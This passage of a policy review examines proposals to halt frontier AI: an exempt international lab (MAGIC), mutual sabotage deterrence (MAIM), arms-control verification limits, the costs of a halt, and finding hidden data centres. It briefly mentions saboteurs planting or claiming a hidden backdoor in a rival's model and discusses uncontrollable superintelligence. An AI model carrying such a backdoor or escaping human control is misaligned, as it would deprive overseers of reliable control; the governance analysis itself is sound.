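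An exemption for training by the armed forces alone would therefore cover very little training in the United States at present. To keep getting better models, the Pentagon would need an exemption for its suppliers, much like the one in Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act. OpenAI and Google could then continue their largest training runs for a military customer, and the limit would mainly stop them from selling the resulting models to the public. In China, where civilian companies already have to help the state, the government could describe almost any laboratory's work as military.

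### One exempt laboratory

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a different kind of exemption in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. An international body, MAGIC, would be the only organisation allowed to train models above 10^24 FLOP. National militaries would have to stay below that limit like everyone else.

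Member states would order cloud-computing companies to block larger training runs by anyone else, and would refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to non-member states. Miotti, who also wrote the 2023 draft treaty, added a middle tier in *Taking control* (2023). Companies could train models between a lower "danger threshold" and the ban if they first convinced regulators that the models were safe. MAGIC could change both thresholds. It would also maintain, and practise using, an emergency system for shutting down dangerous training runs and withdrawing models from use.

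Researchers in the laboratory would first try to reproduce the abilities of models about as capable as GPT-4 in designs that people could understand and whose limits they could predict. They would move on to more capable systems only if this worked, and then slowly. If they could not prove a system safe, they would stop building and wait for new evidence. The laboratory would be cut off from the internet and might be in a neutral country such as Singapore. Its scientists would face background checks and could go to prison for leaking secrets.

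Hausenloy and colleagues hoped that states would join because they would share the benefits and have a say in how AI developed. The first benefits would come from specialised systems for scientific work such as medicine, and general-purpose AI might follow much later. Most countries have no prospect of building a frontier model alone, so joining would give them something they could not otherwise get.

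The paper concentrates on why states would join, but similar incentives might also discourage cheating. Under a plain halt, a state could get more advanced AI only through a secret project. Under MAGIC, members could expect a share of the common project's results, and would risk losing it if other members caught them cheating. This incentive would be weakest for the United States and China, which could plausibly build such systems themselves and might want a military lead over each other more than a share of the results.

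A monopoly could also make the research safer. Companies have a reason to cut corners when a competitor might beat them, and Miotti argues that MAGIC could work without that pressure because the limit would restrict everyone else. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives further reasons for an international project, which it calls a "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory. Each additional frontier developer may bring new safety and security risks, so one shared project could be less dangerous than several national ones. The shared project would also face fewer doubts about its legitimacy, especially if its members were accountable to voters and came from every region.

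### Whether any developer can be trusted

Nobody learns how to control a superintelligence just because competition is removed, so the main argument for a halt applies to an international laboratory such as MAGIC as much as to a company or an army. If training runs just above the limit might be catastrophic, they are just as dangerous inside MAGIC, and if they are safe, states will ask why their own important projects cannot exceed the limit too. Security that keeps thieves out may not contain an AI much cleverer than the people guarding it.

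Miotti himself supplies much of the evidence for this objection. In criticising the AI companies' voluntary safety policies, he writes that "the safeguards do not exist" and that experts do not know how to demonstrate that a powerful system is safe. The laboratory's promise to stop if it could not prove safety would therefore apply from the start. If its directors kept the promise strictly, they could do little above the existing frontier until the science improved, which would make the exemption nearly useless, while relaxing it would mean taking the risk that the limit was supposed to prevent.

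The best reply is that safety research may need large models, and that a single careful laboratory is the least bad place to experiment on them. That would justify allowing particular experiments, with a further limit that the laboratory could not exceed, but not continuing to build more capable systems. Even the small experiments would carry some danger. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that methods for getting the same ability from smaller models could, if they leaked, make the largest existing models far more capable.

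Another difficulty is who would control the laboratory. Hausenloy and colleagues want every country to be able to join, but they would admit only a select group to the most advanced research, because wide access would make theft easier. Most members would then have to trust the few states whose scientists worked inside. They suggest choosing staff for expertise while keeping a broad mix of nationalities, but they do not say who would command a superintelligence if the project succeeded. They also deliberately leave aside whether governments would agree to such a plan.

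### Later versions

Several later proposals keep a joint laboratory but change what it may do. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) compares MAGIC with a treaty drafted by Tolga Bilge, which would reserve training above 10^23 FLOP for a joint laboratory, and with a plan by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues, which also includes a joint laboratory. Some of these proposals add a second, higher limit that would bind the laboratory too. This improves on MAGIC because the member states would decide in advance how large the laboratory's training runs could be.

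Other proposed joint projects have little to do with a halt. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that a group of "bridge powers" build frontier models together to protect their sovereignty, economies and national security. It estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity. The partnership would add another frontier developer, so the argument that a single laboratory ends the race does not apply to it. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026) sets out the advantages and disadvantages of an international project and includes a plain-English draft treaty. Its author describes it as work in progress and does not plan to take the research further.

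Miotti's 2023 treaty is stricter than his plan for MAGIC because it mentions no exempt laboratory. Under the treaty, an international agency would research highly powerful AI and could lift the limit once it had "compelling evidence" that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. Miotti does not say whether the agency could exceed the limit to get that evidence. The MIRI draft rules out a joint superintelligence project for as long as the agreement lasts, because Article I, according to MIRI's summary, bars the signatories themselves from developing superintelligence.

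Miotti, who founded and runs the nonprofit ControlAI, now campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In the February 2026 Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence (with Andrea Miotti)*, he argued for a worldwide prohibition on AI systems that can outsmart and overpower humans. In Canada, ControlAI has asked the government to negotiate a "trust but verify" agreement that would prohibit superintelligence, and members of parliament from several parties have backed its statement. Miotti no longer asks governments first for an exempt laboratory, but his campaign doesn't amount to a rejection of MAGIC, since a ban could in principle coexist with a joint laboratory that stopped well short of superintelligence.

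## The case for mutual sabotage threats instead of a treaty

A halt without exceptions and a limit that exempts militaries both require governments to sign an agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how states might restrain each other without one. Dan Hendrycks directs the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt ran Google for ten years, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Any state that tries to dominate the others through AI can expect them to sabotage its project, so no state tries. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering a devastating one in return.

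### How the threats would work

A state that alone had superintelligence might quickly design weapons its rivals couldn't match, and might even find a way to disable their nuclear arsenals. A promise to use it only for peaceful purposes would not reassure them. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), replying to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, give the example of Russia, which would take no comfort from such a promise by the United States. The rivals would also be in danger if the state lost control of its AI. A government that sees a rival getting close to superintelligence therefore has a reason to stop the project, whether or not it expects the project to go well.

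A powerful state also has the means to sabotage a rival's AI project. Frontier training needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and too hot to put underground easily. Most AI laboratories have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks on an escalation ladder. A state might begin by secretly degrading a training run, then move to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. The rival can back down at any stage. If both governments expect this, neither has much to gain by starting such a project.

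The main trigger for sabotage under MAIM is what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves and each generation builds the next. The threat isn't tied to any number of FLOP, so states could keep training and selling large models short of that point. MAIM would therefore restrict far less AI development than a ban on training above 10^24 FLOP.

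The arrangement works only if each side can see what the other is building. The facilities must also stay easy to damage, and the damage must last long enough to matter. Both sides must know roughly what would provoke an attack, and must understand the escalation ladder well enough not to mistake a limited attack for the start of a war. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect these conditions to hold without effort, so they want governments to discuss their red lines, avoid fortifying AI projects against sabotage, and build data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people.

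The case also depends on leaders believing that their state's survival is at stake. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that it would be. He argues that nuclear states would remain almost impossible to conquer, because even a very capable AI could not reliably destroy a well-prepared nuclear arsenal in one blow. Nobody could rehearse the attack under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys or keep its control systems off any network. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, Mazarr adds that superintelligence will probably arrive in small steps and unevenly across fields, so no single moment would give one side total mastery.

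If Fearon and Mazarr are right, sabotaging a rival's AI is hardly worth the risk. But Karl Mueller, writing in the same volume as Fearon, says that leaders' expectations about AI affect the risk of an attack more than the technology's actual progress does. Two governments that were both wrong about superintelligence could therefore settle into MAIM or go to war.

### Recognising the trigger

Nuclear deterrence has an obvious trigger, the launch of a missile. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI development has no equally clear trigger. A state can advance in steps so small that none seems to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing.

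David Abecassis, who co-wrote the MIRI draft agreement, raises further problems in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), which presents his own view. A recursion might go too fast for a rival to notice and respond. Moving the trigger earlier, to the point where models become capable of a recursion, doesn't help much, because a model that is better at programming in general is usually also better at AI research. And if developers can't foresee what their own next model can do, a foreign intelligence service is even less likely to.

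Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. They also think vague threats can work. American generals have indicated that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without saying exactly how destructive it would have to be. Nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because everyone would notice if the grid went down, whereas a laboratory can hand its research over to AI gradually, without any such event.

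Hendrycks and Khoja's better answer is that governments can keep talking about what they would tolerate and, if talking fails, use a small act of sabotage to warn a rival that it has gone too far. But this is hard to reconcile with another of their replies. Wildeford and Delaney had objected that AI attacks may be hard to trace, and Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM doesn't need attribution, because the risk of sabotage discourages a project no matter who the saboteur might be. That may be true of the risk in general, but a warning works only if the rival knows who sent it. A government that can't tell who damaged its data centre doesn't know whose red line it has crossed or whom to negotiate with, and it may retaliate against the wrong country.

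### Seeing inside a rival's projects

States can use spies and satellites to count a rival's chips and data centres, but those counts are an imperfect guide to how close the rival is to superintelligence. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) describes two possible errors. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and prepare to attack, when China was only planning a nationwide cloud-computing service. Or it might miss a new algorithm that let China overtake it with modest hardware. Something like the second error has already happened on a small scale. DeepSeek built its R1 model for much less than American frontier models cost, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said its release in January 2025 had surprised them.

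The surveillance that MAIM requires could also speed up the race it is meant to restrain, because a spy who can tell how far a project has got can often steal its methods too. The United States alone has at least a dozen frontier laboratories, and Arnold doubts that either country's intelligence services could follow all the work that matters. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI-assisted inspection to help once projects become smaller or more spread out, but those tools don't exist yet.

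Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right that the fear doesn't come from their proposal, but a state that has prepared its attacks and announced that it will use them is more likely to act on a false alarm. Mazarr quotes a warning about "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror" from the commentary that he, Iskander Rehman and Mueller published for RAND in 2025.

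### Stuxnet and lasting damage

The best-known sabotage of a rival's strategic technology is Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010. It infected the control systems of uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran and made them spin at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Experts generally attribute it to the United States and Israel, but neither has formally admitted it.

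Stuxnet was only partly successful. Abecassis estimates that it affected about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Iran replaced the broken machines and went on enriching uranium. Estimates of how much time Iran lost vary, partly because nobody knows how fast the programme would have grown without the worm.

An attack on the same scale would delay a large training run only slightly. A developer that lost 11% of its chips would need about 12% more time, so a hundred-day run like the one estimated for Grok 4 would take 112 days. According to Abecassis, even that much damage might be hard to cause, because AI chips are of different makes and belong to different organisations, and operators who noticed the worm could cut the power before it spread.

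Saboteurs could corrupt the model during training instead of attacking the chips, but developers track its performance closely and could return to an earlier saved copy. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* suggests that an attacker could plant a hidden back door in the model, or merely claim to have done so. The victim's armed forces might then be afraid to rely on it. Physical attacks could do more damage, but Mazarr says neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

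In the war games about superintelligence that Abecassis has seen, the two countries often sabotage each other's projects and both carry on more slowly. He admits the sample is small, but he has not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted AI development.

Stuxnet gives some support to the case made by Hendrycks and colleagues. Iran did not go to war over it, so covert sabotage may well be possible without a general conflict. But Iran had no nuclear weapons and was much weaker than the states it suspected of the attack.

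Keeping AI projects easy to sabotage also makes them easier targets for thieves and terrorists, and *Superintelligence Strategy* itself calls for keeping dangerous AI out of their hands. Delaney notes that someone who wanted MAIM to work should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity for AI laboratories, so that rivals could monitor their work and disable it without missiles. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if laboratories did protect themselves well, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which it calls "a dangerously unstable situation."

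### Whether the threat would deter anyone

The RAND commentary objects that a state loses its AI programme whether it stops for fear of sabotage or carries on and is sabotaged. Since the two outcomes are about equally bad, the state might as well carry on and hope that the attack fails.

A formula from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the difference from nuclear deterrence clearer. Suppose a state is considering a nuclear first strike that has a probability π of destroying the enemy's arsenal. The strike costs I to mount, and if it fails the state suffers damage D in return. It gains on average only if the prize is worth more than

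V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π

If I is 1, D is 100 and the chance of success is 10%, the prize would have to be worth more than 910. The danger of retaliation makes the figure this high. The same formula can describe a state building superintelligence under MAIM, if π is the chance that the project survives sabotage. If the saboteurs damage only the project, D is zero and the threshold falls to I ÷ π, which is 10 in the same example. A state that expects to dominate the world would probably accept those odds.

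To deter such a state, its rivals would have to raise D by threatening things it values more than its data centres. Abecassis reaches the same conclusion. MAIM starts as deterrence by denial, which works by making an attempt likely to fail, but sabotage probably can't make failure certain enough. MAIM would then have to become deterrence by punishment, which is usually more likely to escalate.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. Each attack would show that state that its rivals were serious, and protecting its AI project would use up money meant for research. A state that fortified its data centres and refused all talks would also reveal its intentions. These are real advantages, but they amount to slowing a race rather than preventing one. The delay might still be valuable if governments used it to agree on something better.

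### Escalation between nuclear powers

A state planning to attack a nuclear power's data centres has to consider how that power might respond. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which said the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might decide that American superintelligence was a smaller risk than nuclear retaliation. The threat of retaliation can therefore deter sabotage, and a leading state might threaten a massive response and hide its data centres rather than slow down.

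Mueller thinks some attacks would be limited or ambiguous enough to carry little risk of a nuclear response, although nobody can be sure in advance which attacks those are. Most of the attacks a state could risk under MAIM are too weak to stop a well-funded project, and those strong enough to stop it could start a war. Delaney lists nuclear explosions high above the United States among the possible measures. He thinks their electromagnetic pulses could set AI development back by years, but they would also wreck electrical equipment of every kind.

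He is nevertheless less dismissive than most critics. He takes China as the state that feels threatened and gives three estimates, each assuming that the one before it holds:

- a 70% chance that China expects American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless
- a 60% chance that its attacks then delay American AI by at least six months
- a 60% chance that the United States then backs down rather than risk a world war

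Multiplying these estimates gives about 25%. They are one researcher's judgement, made without data, but they are a reasonable reminder that MAIM could partly work. Even then, Delaney says, it might not last for years unless each side could check that the other wasn't secretly preparing a breakout.

### The threat as a route to a treaty

Hendrycks and colleagues think their approach has a great advantage over a negotiated halt because a government can prepare sabotage without its rivals' consent. They expect wary states to reject a voluntary halt unless someone can both detect violations and stop them, and they say the threat of sabotage can stop violations. It could also help detect them. A state that feared an attack based on a misunderstanding would have a reason to let inspectors in, and its rivals could demand inspections in return for leaving its data centres alone. Hendrycks and Khoja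 accept that the more stable versions of MAIM include verification and enforcement. They hope to hold off the most dangerous projects for some years while states build that system.

Abecassis finds it circular to use sabotage threats to obtain inspections. To get inspections, a state must threaten to attack when its rival crosses a red line, but without inspections it can't tell when that has happened. It could instead threaten unrelated targets until the rival allowed inspections, but he calls this blackmail and expects states to resist. His criticism is strongest where spying reveals little. If spies could see enough to make the first threats believable, inspections might gradually replace spying.

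Abecassis would keep the threats but move the trigger much earlier, to the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which rivals can observe far more easily than a recursion. This comes close to the halt in the MIRI draft, which he helped write. But under the MIRI draft states would know what they were forbidden to do and force would be a last resort, while MAIM starts with the threat of force in the hope that limits and inspections follow.

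Two RAND proposals reject threats of sabotage. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI, and to make their data centres and societies harder to disrupt. He argues that peace in the Cold War depended on each side's ability to hit back after an attack, whereas MAIM depends on a constant readiness to strike first. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster however AI develops, without trying to win the race or slow it down. Both plans would leave a dangerous project running, so they suit people who fear a war over AI more than they fear superintelligence.

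### What governments have done

According to Mazarr, neither the United States nor China seems to think the way MAIM predicts. American officials assume that their country is ahead and can stay there. Most reports on China suggest that its experts see a gradual competition, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let American companies reach advanced AI first and then copy them. It would then want to spy on their data centres and have little reason to destroy them.

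American policy under President Trump is close to what Hendrycks and colleagues warned against. According to *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), an opinion article in Common Dreams, an executive order of November 2025 described a race for global technological dominance and compared the urgency of the task to that of the Manhattan Project. If MAIM describes how states behave, an open American bid for the lead should by now be drawing threats of sabotage from Beijing, even though the order isn't a formal answer to the theory. Mazarr's account gives no sign of such threats, but this may mean only that Chinese leaders don't yet believe superintelligence is near.

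## The case that a halt cannot or should not be enforced

Many people reject a halt in any form. Some believe that rival states could never check each other's AI closely enough to enforce one, and others think a halt would do more harm than good even if everyone obeyed it. Better inspection methods might win over the first group, but not the second.

### Why rivals rarely limit their arms

The best-developed argument that states can't enforce a halt comes from research on arms control in general. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, and rivals could often keep the same balance of power for less by agreeing to limit their weapons. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why they seldom do. The usual answer is that each side fears the other will cheat, but they find this incomplete, because a state that wants to prove its honesty can let inspectors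 in. Their own explanation has four steps:

1. A state will keep to a limit only if its rivals would probably catch it cheating in time to respond.
2. If spies and satellites can't see enough, the state has to admit inspectors.
3. Inspectors who look closely enough to find banned weapons also learn other things, such as where the state's defences are weak.
4. An agreement is therefore possible only if some level of inspection reveals enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather use what it has learned to attack or out-arm the state.

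Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off and express it in a mathematical model. Suppose a state that secretly works on a banned weapon has a chance λ of finishing it in a given period, and its rivals have a chance τ of noticing an unfinished attempt. The work costs k. Having the weapon would be worth G more to the state than being caught and punished, and S is what the agreement saves both sides by sparing them an arms race or a war. Leaving aside a small discount for future gains, an agreement can deter cheating if

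[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

The left side is the most a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. If λ is 10%, S is 10, k is 1 and G is 50, the rivals need a 33% chance of noticing the cheating. If G doubles to 100, they need an 89% chance. For the same reason, a cap of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less inspection than a total ban, under which a few hidden weapons would matter far more. A halt is more like the total ban, since a single hidden project might be enough to build a superintelligence.

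States can reach an agreement even when the temptation to cheat is strong. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspectors learned only whether a state was cheating, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however valuable the weapon. The other information that inspectors pick up prevents agreement. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in disputes over Iraq's weapons programmes, between the world wars and during the Cold War. These arms races account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries.

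Other scholars see political will as the first obstacle. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that inspection methods matter only once both sides are willing to bargain, and doubts that today's adversaries are.

### Technology that armies and civilians share

Almost every military technology also has some civilian use. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe compare 24 military technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses and how widely armies and the civilian economy use each one. Inspectors have to look more closely when the two uses are hard to tell apart, and a close look exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used.

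| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to a deal | Warships and aircraft: states can mostly watch from outside |
| Military use hard to recognise | Nuclear technology: states accept close inspections | Drones and cyber weapons: hardly any deals |

Vaynman and Volpe call the worst combination, in the bottom right of the table, a "dead zone". It contains drones, cyber weapons, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and post-1970 space technology. States have reached an agreement on only one of these five, biotechnology, and that agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious verification problems. Nuclear technology falls outside the dead zone because it has so few uses. A civilian nuclear programme can hide work on a bomb, but inspectors at an enrichment plant learn little about a country's tanks or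 aircraft.

Five technologies are a small sample, and states may have had other reasons not to limit them. The pattern still gives supporters of a halt good reason to worry if AI belongs in the same group.

### Where AI chips fit

In a chapter of Kreps and colleagues' 2025 volume, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. The same algorithms can manage a company's supply chain or direct a swarm of drones, and inspectors might have to see a model's code and training data to know what it was for. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The volume's editors say its contributors broadly agree that traditional arms control is ill-suited to artificial general intelligence.

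Vaynman and Volpe's objection is mainly about inspecting models, whereas a halt would limit chips and computation. Their 2023 study leaves out components such as microprocessors, so the theory is untested on AI chips. They expected most of the omitted technologies to be widely used and to have military and civilian uses that are hard to tell apart, but added that states had had little reason to limit them. Different parts of a halt also seem to fall in different parts of the table.

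Like the battleships of the 1920s, advanced chip factories and the largest data centres are huge, slow to build and hard to hide. But a cluster of 16 H100s could fit in many buildings, and Coe and Vaynman expect small items that could be in many places to need more intrusive inspections. The trade-off between checking compliance and protecting secrets is probably worst inside a declared data centre. The same chips there can train a forbidden model or run a permitted one, and a bank and a defence ministry may both be customers. Inspectors who checked the computations might learn secrets belonging to either.

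If a halt bound everyone, inspectors would only have to decide whether a training run was too large, not whether it was military or civilian. In a footnote, Coe and Vaynman discuss the similar idea of banning all mechanised vehicles in the 1920s and 1930s. Such a ban would have been much easier to check than one on military vehicles alone, but the powers of the time would have lost the value of cars and lorries to their economies. Widening an AI halt would likewise make it easier to check but sacrifice more civilian benefit.

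Better technology could weaken the third step in Coe and Vaynman's argument, that inspectors can't detect cheating without learning other secrets. In the 1980s, American negotiators devised a sensor for a Soviet missile factory that could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of a banned type without revealing the design of the others. Nobody can settle from theory whether engineers can build something similar for data centres. Better satellites would also help, because states would need fewer inspections. But technical progress could also make a halt harder to enforce, because inspectors have to find smaller clusters as developers learn to build the same model with fewer operations.

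### An AI cartel instead of a halt

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe propose instead to leave AI itself unlimited and make its military uses easier to recognise. An "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would agree on standards for AI in weapons. Military systems might have to carry a verifiable digital watermark, run on special hardware or keep a checkable record of their reasoning. Allies would have to follow the standards to receive military AI or security guarantees. Vaynman and Volpe compare this with the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members restrict nuclear exports to countries outside it.

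Some people expect companies to join because governments are big customers and exclusion is expensive. American chemical companies, for example, stood to lose up to $600 million a year if they stayed outside the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The cartel would make military build-ups more visible, so that rivals had less reason to suspect each other and could still agree to limit particular weapons later. It would not stop anyone from training AI. In a note, Vaynman and Volpe concede that the cartel could work only if the first state to build artificial general intelligence did not gain an overwhelming advantage, and if nobody could keep a lead secret for long. Most supporters of a halt reject the first assumption. The proposal also addresses a different problem, managing an arms race in AI-enhanced weapons, and would not prevent an accident with an uncontrollable AI.

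Vaynman and Volpe also say that AI lacks the choke points of technologies that depend on rare materials or specialised factories. This claim is hard to reconcile with the world's dependence on ASML and TSMC for advanced chips. Their better evidence is that Chinese companies such as DeepSeek kept producing competitive models despite American export controls.

Muhammad Amir, a doctoral researcher at Deakin University, likewise thinks a pause is out of reach. In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, he points out that within a year of tighter American controls, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for Huawei phones, which the controls were meant to prevent. This shows that a determined state can get round a rival's restrictions, but it is weaker evidence against a treaty that the state had signed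 and whose inspectors it had admitted.

Amir would settle for rules that benefit each state whatever its rivals do, such as requiring a human to authorise lethal force and keeping a direct line open between governments in a crisis. Neither rule would limit how capable AI becomes.

### What the world would give up

People who oppose a halt on principle often begin with the benefits it would delay. More capable AI might speed up medical research and economic growth, so people could lose their lives or livelihoods with each year of delay. President Trump expects AI to be "bigger than the industrial revolution", as Mint's *Trump’s AI game plan* reported in September 2026.

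Whether a halt would save lives overall depends heavily on how many deaths advanced AI would prevent, as a rough calculation shows. About 60 million people die each year. If a ten-year halt delayed treatments that would have prevented 1% of those deaths, 6 million more people would die. With 8 billion people alive, the halt would still save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. But if superintelligence would prevent half of all deaths and the halt lasted twenty years, 600 million more people would die, and the halt would have to reduce the risk by more than 7.5 percentage points. That is three-quarters of the 10% risk that MIRI cites as reason enough for a halt.

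The best reply is that a halt would leave existing models and much specialised medical AI available, so the world would lose only the benefits that need more capable general-purpose models. Those might be the largest benefits, but people would get them only if developers could keep such models under control. The size of the benefits and risks is an empirical question, though nobody can yet measure either. People must also make value judgements about whether to count those not yet born, which would make extinction far worse, and about how much danger some people may impose on everyone else for the sake of a cure.

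Opponents also fear that a halt would give the lead to whoever cheats. Amir argues that honest states would slow down at once without knowing whether their rivals had done the same. Writing about arms control in general, the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026) says that the United States tends to keep to agreements long after its opponents have broken them. If so, detecting a violation would not be enough, because the United States might keep complying anyway.

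Supporters of a halt can answer that early detection would give honest states time to respond, and that a superintelligence nobody can control would not give a cheater a useful lead. This dispute is almost entirely empirical and depends on how quickly inspectors could find a secret project, whether governments would act on the evidence, and whether the cheater could control what it built.

A third objection is to the powers that governments would need to monitor small computing clusters and restrict research. Scher and colleagues suggest safeguards against abuse of these powers, and history can give some idea of whether they would work. But how much freedom people should give up for safety, and who may make that choice for them, are questions of values.

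Sarah Kreps, in the volume that bears her name, worries that delay could be dangerous. She thinks the most dangerous time may be the period before artificial general intelligence arrives, when states can't tell how far their rivals have progressed and may misjudge them, so a faster and more open race could be safer than a slow one. Miles Brundage replies in the same volume that speed already makes developers cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument is empirical, and it counts most against a halt that states cannot verify, because inspections would remove some of the uncertainty she fears.

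### Who opposes a halt in 2026

The most powerful opponent of a halt is the US government. Trump dismissed even a slowdown two days after the heads of the AI companies called for one (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). He called the warnings exaggerated and blamed "negative forces" (NPR, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). In a post that month, he promised that the United States would in no way hinder or slow the industry's growth (quoted in iDNES.cz, *Trump se opřel do kritiků umělé inteligence*). On 29 September he said again that he would "never stifle" it, and called for companies to regulate themselves.

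Trump's stated reasons are economic growth and competition with China. He told reporters that the race would have "a winner and a loser" and that the United States was "leading by a lot". A large lead weakens the argument from competition, because a country that is far ahead can slow down with less risk of being overtaken than one that is only just ahead. Trump's view of the race also conflicts with an assumption in Vaynman and Volpe's case against arms control, which is that the major powers will reach each milestone at about the same time and the winner will gain no lasting advantage. If that assumption is correct, a state would gain less from cheating on a halt than Trump fears.

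Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that the president's allies consider AI companies' concerns overblown or self-serving, and that Congress is divided. Garekar lists leaders from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google among the supporters of a coordinated slowdown, but that does not commit them to supporting a ban backed by force, which is a far more severe measure.

Political opposition to a halt might fade before the problem of inspection does. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that changes of leadership and other domestic upheavals can make arms control between adversaries possible (summarised in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*).

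## Whether hidden training could be found, and for how long

Inspectors can watch only the computers they know about, so a halt depends on how well states can find the rest. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a pro-halt essay on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that AI needs so much computing power and electricity that states could probably identify and monitor every relevant facility. That is roughly true of the largest data centres today but much less true of smaller ones, and better training methods keep reducing the size of the data centre a cheater would need.

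Koopmanschap and Barten divide the inspectors' work into three tasks: stopping known chips from doing forbidden training, making sure that new chips go only to monitored sites, and finding existing chips that someone has hidden. The eight proposals they compared focus mostly on known chips, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. If a dangerous training run comes to need fewer chips, operators can still switch off known chips, and states can still watch the few factories that make new ones. Hidden chips become harder to find, because they fit in a smaller facility that looks like an ordinary building, and there are far more buildings of that size to check.

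### Satellites and power records

Cooling equipment usually reveals a data centre. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and fits into a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. It normally needs rows of tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual for a building that small. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

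A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket. A cluster of 100 fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning, and an analyst would find nothing in an overhead photograph to identify it.

For satellites, Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below 10 MW, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four sites are too few to show exactly where detection starts to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They don't give the program's false-alarm rate, which would matter a great deal when searching a whole country.

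Electricity records can narrow the search, because data centres draw a high, steady load. But so do smelters, paper mills, large hospitals and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency sites with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. Worldwide, there may be between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW. A foreign government would also need the local power company's help to get the records, and a cheating state could withhold that help.

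Aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but they need permission to fly over the country and still show only the outside of a building. Ground sensors can pick up vibrations from cooling machinery, even at an underground site, but only from close by. This makes them useful for confirming a suspicion about a site, but not for searching a whole country.

All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state did try, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal. This part of their analysis matters most for a treaty between rivals, but they call it very uncertain.

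### Counting the chips

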